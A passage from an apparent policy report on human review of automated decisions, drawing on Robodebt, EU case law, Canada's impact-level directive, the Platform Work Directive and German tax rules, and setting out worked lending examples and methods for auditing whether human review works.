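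The staff who remained in the process could do little to help. In January 2017 a long-serving employee told a journalist about the scheme's errors. According to a summary of the employee's account, officers were not allowed to check the program's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied.

#### Why it went on for four years

By the end of 2016, newspapers and welfare groups were criticising the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated it and concluded in April 2017 that it followed the law. But the Royal Commission found that two government departments had deceived the Ombudsman's office, partly by withholding legal advice. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It judged both officials' conduct seriously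 corrupt.

Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal, but its rulings didn't stop the scheme either. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions on social security, and that the agency tell senior officials about significant cases. Without such arrangements, the agency can keep sending the same faulty demand to thousands of others after one person wins an appeal.

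The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The scheme ended soon after the government's senior legal adviser warned in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government then cancelled every debt based on averaging, whether or not the person had contested it. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

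Compensation for the harm was separate, and people had to ask for it. A court approved a A$475 million settlement on 23 June 2026, but only eligible people who registered by mid-May can receive a share, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people registered, while the scheme affected an estimated 450,000, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Not everyone affected was eligible, so these figures don't show what proportion of eligible people failed to claim.

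### The worked example, split into two groups

In the invented lending example, 25% of wrongly refused applicants contest the decision, but this rate could differ widely between groups. Suppose a quarter of the 8,000 wrongly refused people are digitally excluded, and only 4% of them contest, compared with 32% of the others. Reviewers still correct 80% of the wrong refusals they see if they review only contested decisions, and 30% if they review every refusal.

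| Group | Wrong refusals | People who contest | Corrected under contested-decisions review | Corrected under all-decisions review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digitally excluded | 2,000 | 80 (4%) | 64 (3.2%) | 600 (30%) |
| Everyone else | 6,000 | 1,920 (32%) | 1,536 (25.6%) | 1,800 (30%) |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 (25%) | 1,600 (20%) | 2,400 (30%) |

Reviewing every refusal corrects more than nine times as many mistakes for digitally excluded people as reviewing only contested refusals. They make up a quarter of applicants and receive 536 of the 800 extra corrections. The two designs perform almost equally well for most applicants.

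The lender could easily miss the problem, because its reviewers treat both groups' complaints alike and overturn the same share of wrong refusals in each. The groups differ in how often they complain, and that won't show up in the overturn rate.

#### What a reviewer can't see in the file

The table assumes that a reviewer who checks every refusal catches 30% of the mistakes in both groups. That rate is probably too high for digitally excluded people. Someone who struggled with the application form may have typed the wrong income or failed to upload a document, and the file may still look complete and consistent to the reviewer.

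Reviewing every refusal would still help digitally excluded people more, even if reviewers caught far fewer mistakes. If they caught only 10% of the mistakes in these files, they would correct 200, compared with the 64 corrected through complaints. Reviewing only contested decisions would be better for this group if the catch rate fell below 3.2%.

Under Robodebt, an officer who had to apply the averaging rule and couldn't look at earlier evidence would have confirmed almost every false debt. Adding such an officer to each case would have slowed the scheme without making it fairer. Officers in the earlier system had a better chance of finding the truth because they could ask the recipient and the employer.

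### Making it easier to contest

#### Reasons that reveal the mistake

EU law became more specific about what an explanation must contain in February 2025, when the EU's highest court ruled on case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

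According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. Mondaq, a legal news site, adds that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be concise and intelligible enough.

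The Court suggested telling people how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. Our bank could write: "Our records show an unpaid debt of €2,000. Without it, we would have approved your loan."

But such a statement can be true and useless. The bank might tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned €300 a month more. She would not learn from this that her record still lists a debt she has repaid. She needs to see the main entries that counted against her as well as the changes that would have helped.

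A company can no longer refuse an explanation, as SCHUFA did, just by calling its method a trade secret. If it believes the information is protected, it must give that information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The Court also ruled out national laws that, as a rule, deny access when a trade secret is at stake.

But the judgment concerns information that people request. The customer had already won in an Austrian court and had to return because the firm still hadn't given a proper explanation. Popescu Ljungholm observes that such rulings help people with the resources, knowledge and stamina to go to court. To help everyone else, the bank would have to put the explanation in the refusal itself, in language they can read. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, cited by the Civil Justice Council, writes all its online communications,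 including decisions, for a reading age of roughly 11 to 14.

#### Paper, telephone and face-to-face help

The Royal Commission wanted Australians to be able to deal with the welfare agency online, by telephone or in person, and recommended more face-to-face support for vulnerable people. Ranchordás argues that offline routes should have the same value as online ones. A bank that answers online complaints in a week but letters in two months doesn't meet that standard, even though it accepts both.

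Transformative Private Law points out that EU law imposes no general duty on courts or public authorities to keep an equivalent offline route. Legislators who want such a duty have to write it into the right to review. They could require that a telephone call counts as a complaint, that the same deadline applies to every channel, and that nobody draws conclusions from a person's decision to use paper.

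Britain and Denmark also offer help with using online services, often through libraries and charities. This help suits people who mainly lack confidence. Ranchordás warns that some similar American programmes depend on technology companies and may expose users to profiling. People shouldn't have to hand over more personal data to get help with a benefits complaint.

An organisation can estimate the benefit of adding a telephone line. Suppose the line raised the contest rate among the lender's digitally excluded applicants from 4% to 16%. Another 240 wrongly refused people would contest, and reviewers would correct 192 more mistakes. The extra reviews would cost £9,600, or £50 per correction, excluding the cost of the line and of complaints from people the lender had rightly refused. Even then, 87% of the mistakes in this group would remain.

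#### Advocates and group complaints

An advocate can recognise a mistake, find the right office and remember the deadline for someone who can't. The Royal Commission suggested considering a national telephone line to help advocacy groups reach the welfare agency more easily. It also wanted the government to weigh the public value of legal aid and community legal centres when deciding their funding. A bank could help at little cost by accepting complaints from a relative or adviser with the applicant's permission.

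Advocates who see many cases may also notice a pattern that no single client could. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a person can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on her behalf, and member states may let such organisations complain without anyone's authorisation. Complaints made without authorisation can help people who don't know that a program has assessed them.

Group actions can win money and changes that individuals couldn't obtain. The Robodebt class action began with Katherine Prygodicz, whom the agency had twice pursued for a debt of more than A$14,000. The government settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. But group actions are slow. The agency raised the first of these debts in 2015, and the administrator of the new settlement expects payments to people who chose an individual assessment to begin in mid-2028.

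The Public Law Project's contacts found that settlements can also leave the system unchanged. A regulator could require any organisation that settles a complaint about an automated decision to report whether the same fault affected other people. The complainant would still get a quick answer, and the organisation would have to look for the others affected.

#### Automatic review for people at risk

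None of these measures helps someone who never responds. An organisation can review decisions about some people without waiting for a complaint, but it has to know who they are. The Royal Commission recommended that the Australian agency use markers to record circumstances likely to affect a person's ability to respond to checks. It also recommended that these markers not expire automatically and that staff speak to the person before removing one.

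If digitally excluded people make up a quarter of everyone the lender refuses, reviewing all 25,000 of their refusals for five minutes each would cost about £83,000. At the original catch rate of 30%, reviewers would correct 600 mistakes. If the lender's records identified only half of these people, reviewers would correct 300 mistakes in that half. The other half would still have to complain to get a review, and only about 32 of them would get a correction.

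Markers will always miss people, because someone who can't use the website may never have told the organisation. Markers also require the organisation to hold sensitive information about health, literacy or family circumstances. In *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, Ranchordás (2024) is wary of making many exceptions for individuals, because public authorities must also be consistent and efficient. An automatic review avoids part of this difficulty because it leaves the rules for granting a loan or benefit unchanged and only applies them more carefully to that person.

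A missing reply is a simpler signal in some cases. Robodebt applied the average when a recipient didn't reply. An agency could instead have an officer telephone the recipient and, if that failed, ask the employer for the payslips before raising a debt. The officer wouldn't need to know whether the person was ill, had moved house or couldn't open the online letter. This works when the organisation has asked a question and expects an answer, but it works less well for a refused loan, because most people who don't reply have nothing to dispute.

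## Combining the two designs and checking that review works

An agency that has an officer telephone people who don't reply is already mixing the two designs. A human steps in without waiting for a complaint, but only when a particular signal appears. Other mixed designs bring in a human based on how much is at stake, the kind of decision, what the person wrote on the form, or how uncertain the program's prediction is.

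### Sorting by stakes in Canada

Canada's federal government scores each program before using it and assigns it one of four impact levels under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Level I decisions have little effect and are usually easy to reverse, while Level IV decisions often have irreversible effects. A human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but the program may decide alone at Levels I and II.

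The directive also covers programs that only assist an officer, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore can't avoid the directive's rules by having an employee make the final decision, though a controller sometimes can under the GDPR.

The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to improve testing and make senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The draft amendments, published as *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), still required a human to make the final decision at the top two impact levels. At the lower levels, they added a requirement that staff be able to override the program. The adopted wording may differ, so a department should take its exact duties from the appendix on impact levels in the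 amended directive.

#### How a program gets its level

Departments score their own programs with a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what the department does to reduce it, worth up to 77. A program with 26% to 50% of the risk points is at Level II, and one with 51% to 75% is at Level III.

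If a department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, it can deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose a program scores 95 of the 169 risk points, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to about 81 points, or 48%, which puts it at Level II. Decisions may now be made without human involvement, although a wrong one would harm the person as much as before.

The tool also requires departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the correct one. A department that hasn't found out how its program affects disabled people could end up at a lower level than one that has. A safer rule would give unknown answers the highest score, so that departments had a reason to find out.

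#### Visitor visas

In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined a program that sorts applications for Canadian visitor visas. The immigration department's assessment put the program at Level II, but the department involves humans more than that level requires. The program can find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse one. Officers also check whether applicants the program found eligible should be excluded on other grounds. This resembles the European Commission's 1992 draft, under which a lender could automate approvals but had to study refusals more closely.

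The officers don't see the program's rules or its analysis of the application, so its output can't directly anchor their judgement. But the program also sorts applications by complexity, and the published assessment gives little detail on how this affects their handling. The assessment rates the effect on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

Das and colleagues compared this assessment with applicants' posts on Reddit. Applicants tried to work out how long they would wait and why officers had refused them, often with a job offer or a family visit at stake. One described a friend who was refused a transit visa for lack of money after reporting C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. If the department's account is right, an officer refused that visa, and the applicant still couldn't tell how much money would have been enough.

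Reddit users aren't a representative sample, and their posts can't show that the program caused any particular delay or refusal. But the posts do point to a weakness in sorting by stakes. A department may correctly judge the stakes of the final decision but overlook the harm people suffer while they wait for it.

### Sorting by kind of decision in platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive, (EU) 2024/2831, avoids scoring by naming the decisions that a human must take. They include any decision to restrict, suspend or close the account of a platform worker, such as a driver or courier, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. A program may take many other decisions, such as refusing a payment, but the worker can ask for an explanation and a review. The platform must reply to a request for review within two weeks.

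A driver whose account the platform closes can use both protections, because the right to a review also covers decisions a human made with a program's support. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which can mean changing or abandoning the program. Reviewers need the authority to override the program, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so.

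A list of decisions is harder to manipulate than a score, since anyone can see whether an account is closed. But a platform could stay just outside the list by leaving a driver's account open and offering the driver hardly any trips. The phrase about equivalent harm may cover the worst cases, but a driver who doesn't know that the program has ranked them lower has no reason to complain. A platform may also have an employee take the listed decisions in name only, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspected Uber of doing.

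Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the European Commission urged them that day to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", which suggests that some had not finished. A directive generally can't be enforced directly against a private company, so a driver in a country that missed the deadline may have to rely on the GDPR for now.

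#### Extending the rules to other workplaces

The directive doesn't help a warehouse worker or a bank clerk whose ordinary employer uses similar software. The Commission plans to address algorithmic management in a Quality Jobs Act, which it had not yet proposed by 30 November. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) reported in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that the responsible Commission vice-president, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped it would be proposed in early December. They cite an October survey in which 42% of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger EU companies already used AI or algorithmic management.

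Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to give all workers a right to independent human review and to keep employers responsible for software they buy. They also want employers to bargain with workers' representatives before introducing a system, because software can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. If a warehouse's target is too high for everyone, a reviewer who looks at one worker's warning may find that the program applied the target correctly.

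They support their case with an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting the workers improved job quality and kept the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to show that this would happen everywhere.

### Letting people ask in advance in German tax returns

Since 2017, Germany's Fiscal Code has let a program assess someone's tax without human involvement unless there is a reason for an official to handle the return. The return must include a field for anything the taxpayer thinks an official should consider, and an entry there takes the return out of fully automated processing. For example, someone who has paid for a relative's care and isn't sure whether the cost is deductible can use the field to explain the situation before the program can make a mistake.

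This is much easier than contesting a decision, because the taxpayer doesn't have to notice an error, find the right office or meet a separate deadline. The taxpayer can still object to the assessment afterwards.

Officials also examine returns that the tax authority's risk filters flag, and they can select others themselves. The law also requires a random selection. Because this sample includes returns that neither the taxpayer nor the filters singled out, officials can use it to estimate how often the program makes mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. The appeal figures from American health insurance can't provide this information.

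The field helps only people who know their case is unusual. Our loan applicant would have left it blank, because she didn't know the bank's records still listed her old debt. A bank that copied the German design should therefore show applicants the main entries in their records next to the field. Some people will also write routine remarks in the field, which will send simple cases to an official, so the organisation has to explain clearly what the field is for.

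The German law restricts what the authorities may publish about the risk filters, so that people can't use the details to evade tax. This is reasonable, but it makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the filters single out some groups too often.

### Sending uncertain cases to a human

Many programs calculate a probability before they give an answer, and an organisation can use that probability to decide which cases a human should review. A bank might let its program decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a loan officer.

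Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, measure doubt by entropy:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the applicant will default. Entropy is 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%, and 1 when *p* is 50%. If the bank sets the threshold at 0.81, an officer gets every case in which *p* is between about 25% and 75%.

This measure suits a program that predicts the more likely outcome, but most lenders refuse people at a risk well below 50%. If our bank's limit were 10%, an applicant with an estimated risk of 11% would have an entropy of only 0.5, and the bank would refuse her without review although she was close to the limit. The bank should instead measure how far each applicant is from its own limit.

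#### Hiding the prediction or flagging it

Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of handling uncertain predictions when a human officer makes the decision. With selective abstention, the program withholds its prediction and the officer decides without it. With selective friction, the officer sees the prediction with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain.

Hiding the prediction prevents anchoring, but it also removes information that might have helped. A flag keeps that information, though the officer may ignore the warning or treat it as a reason to refuse. In both versions, the officer sees the confident predictions without a warning. If officers routinely approve those, the bank is in practice making solely automated decisions in those cases.

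#### Why some groups bear more of the burden

A program's predictions tend to be less certain for people who are rare in its training data or have incomplete credit histories. Past discrimination in lending can cause both problems. A neutral threshold will then send more applicants from these groups to manual review, where they may wait longer and the outcome may depend more on which officer reviews the application.

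Suppose the bank has 8,000 applicants from a majority group and 2,000 from a minority. The program's predictions are uncertain for 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, so officers review 800 majority applicants and 600 minority applicants. The minority makes up 20% of the applicants but 43% of those who have to wait for a review.

The extra review could still help them if officers corrected the program's mistakes. Sargeant and colleagues doubt this, citing a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which most overrides were no better than random. They present it as evidence about lenders, but the study examined American judges' bail decisions, so it gives only indirect support. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about cases where the program tentatively recommends a loan and the officer refuses it. The officer may know something the program doesn't, or may be prejudiced against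 the applicant.

Under Britain's Equality Act, a neutral rule can be unlawful indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and isn't a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think that sending more members of such a group through a slower, less consistent process could count as a disadvantage. The bank would then have to show why it couldn't use a less harmful method, such as correcting the program's probabilities for that group. They think flags are easier to defend than hidden predictions, because everyone stays in the same process. Their analysis uses hypothetical cases, and they leave open whether flags lead to better decisions.

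Selective review also misses mistakes that put a score far from the cut-off. Our applicant's score was just below the cut-off, so a bank that reviewed borderline cases would have looked at hers. If the old debt had been larger, the same mistake would have made her score much lower, and the program would have refused her without review.

### Involving people before, after and above the decision

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl considers the reasons for the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right has failed on all counts. Adams-Prassl would replace a general right to a "human in the loop", meaning someone involved in the individual decision, with human involvement before, after and above the loop, so that involvement in each decision is no longer the main safeguard.

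The laws and proposals described so far contain examples of each. In Finland, a named official approves a program's written rules before an authority uses the program. A reviewer can hear a person's complaint after a decision. A head of lending can watch the error rate across decisions and suspend the program that makes them. The EDPS (2025) similarly mentions human judgement during design, live monitoring and later audits.

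Robodebt supports this approach, because anyone with the power to reject income averaging before the scheme began could have prevented all the debts based on it. But staff at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline did notice when the program showed a wrong score, so the verdict that the right has failed on all counts is too sweeping.

People above the loop also miss some individual errors. If a bank's program overlooks one applicant's repaid debt, the bank's error rate won't visibly change, so she still needs someone to look at her file. She can ask for that review herself, but she usually can't make the bank test its program or listen to the people who monitor it.

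### Checking that review works

Organisations can be wrong about which design they are using. ICO's *meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the British regulator examined thought their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence showed that they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. An auditor therefore has to measure what reviewers do, as well as read the procedure they are supposed to follow.

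Checking that review works requires records of when reviewers agree with the program as well as when they override it. Sargeant and colleagues recommend logging how uncertain the prediction was, whether the program flagged it, and whether the human agreed and why. Five measurements based on these records are useful under any of the designs, though each can mislead on its own.

#### Time per case

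A reviewer who spends ten seconds on a 20-page file can't have reviewed it properly, so recording the time spent on each file can expose some inadequate reviews. A longer time doesn't prove that the review was careful, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

Average review times are particularly misleading. Suppose a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each of 90 files and about 45 minutes on each of the other ten. The average is about five minutes, which looks reasonable, although 90% of the applicants got almost no attention. The auditor should look at the whole distribution and compare the times with the length and difficulty of the files, since a short review may be enough if a single document settles the case.

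#### Overturn rate

The share of decisions that reviewers change shows whether they ever use their authority, but not whether they use it well. If reviewers see only contested decisions, this share also depends on who complains.

Suppose two banks each refuse 10,000 applicants, and 800 of the refusals at each bank are wrong. Reviewers at each bank check every refusal and overturn 300, an overturn rate of 3%. At one bank, 240 of the overturned refusals were wrong. At the other, the reviewers picked the 300 at random, so only about 24 were wrong and 276 were right. An auditor who compared only the overturn rates would conclude that the two banks' reviews worked equally well.

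To tell them apart, the auditor can have experienced staff judge a random sample of files without seeing the program's answer or the reviewer's. The sample should include both changed and unchanged decisions. This costs more than counting overrides, and the experienced staff may also miss facts that aren't in the file.

A bank shouldn't set a target for the overturn rate. Reviewers who have to change 5% of decisions can reach the target by changing correct ones.

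#### Planted errors

An auditor can measure the catch rate by adding test files with known errors to the reviewers' normal work. The files should describe invented people, and the bank must remove them before they lead to real loans or refusals. Reviewers should know that tests take place but not which files are tests. Some test files should contain correct decisions, so the auditor can also measure how often reviewers overturn those.

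The result is only an estimate. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate in the test is 70%, but the long-run rate for errors of that kind could plausibly be between about 56% and 81%.

A high score can overstate the share of all errors that reviewers catch, because auditors tend to plant mistakes that a careful person could find in the file, such as an income with an extra zero. Reviewers might catch 90% of those and still miss nearly every repaid debt that is listed as owed, because nothing in the file shows the repayment. The auditor should base some tests on mistakes that came to light through successful complaints, and check whether reviewers ask for the missing evidence. Test errors should also be rare, since reviewers who find one in every third file will probably look harder than usual.

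#### Contest rate by group

Comparing how often different groups contest their refusals can reveal that some people have trouble complaining, but not why. The gap between the groups may also look much smaller than it is.

Among wrongly refused applicants in the invented lending example, 4% of digitally excluded people contest, compared with 32% of other people. But the lender doesn't know which refusals were wrong, so it can only calculate the share of all refused applicants who contest. Suppose digitally excluded people make up a quarter of all refused applicants, and 3% of rightly refused people in each group contest.

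| Group | Refusals | Contested | Contest rate the lender sees | Contest rate among the wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digitally excluded | 25,000 | 770 | 3.1% | 4% |
| Everyone else | 75,000 | 3,990 | 5.3% | 32% |

Wrongly refused people in one group are eight times as likely to contest as those in the other, but the lender might see the difference between 3.1% and 5.3% as minor. Rightly refused people are far more numerous, and their complaints hide most of the gap. To see it, the auditor needs to examine a random sample of uncontested refusals in each group and estimate how many were wrong.

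Measuring this by group also requires information about people's circumstances, which the organisation may not have or may not be allowed to use. It can start with information it already holds, such as whether someone applied online or on paper and whether they asked for help.

#### Repeat errors

An auditor should also count how often a cause of error leads to another wrong decision after the organisation has learned of that cause. This count shows whether successful complaints lead to corrections for other people. The Canadian draft amendments required departments to record complaints and human overrides and use them to find and fix problems.

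The count depends on how staff classify mistakes. If they record every successful complaint about a repaid debt as "new information from customer", the bank will appear to have no repeat errors, even though the program is still using old records. The auditor should read some of the complaints instead of relying on the categories.

The number can also fall because people have stopped complaining. For each confirmed error, the auditor should therefore search the bank's records for other decisions with the same cause, and note how many it finds and how long the bank took to correct them. This search can't find errors whose cause no complaint, test or random check has yet revealed.
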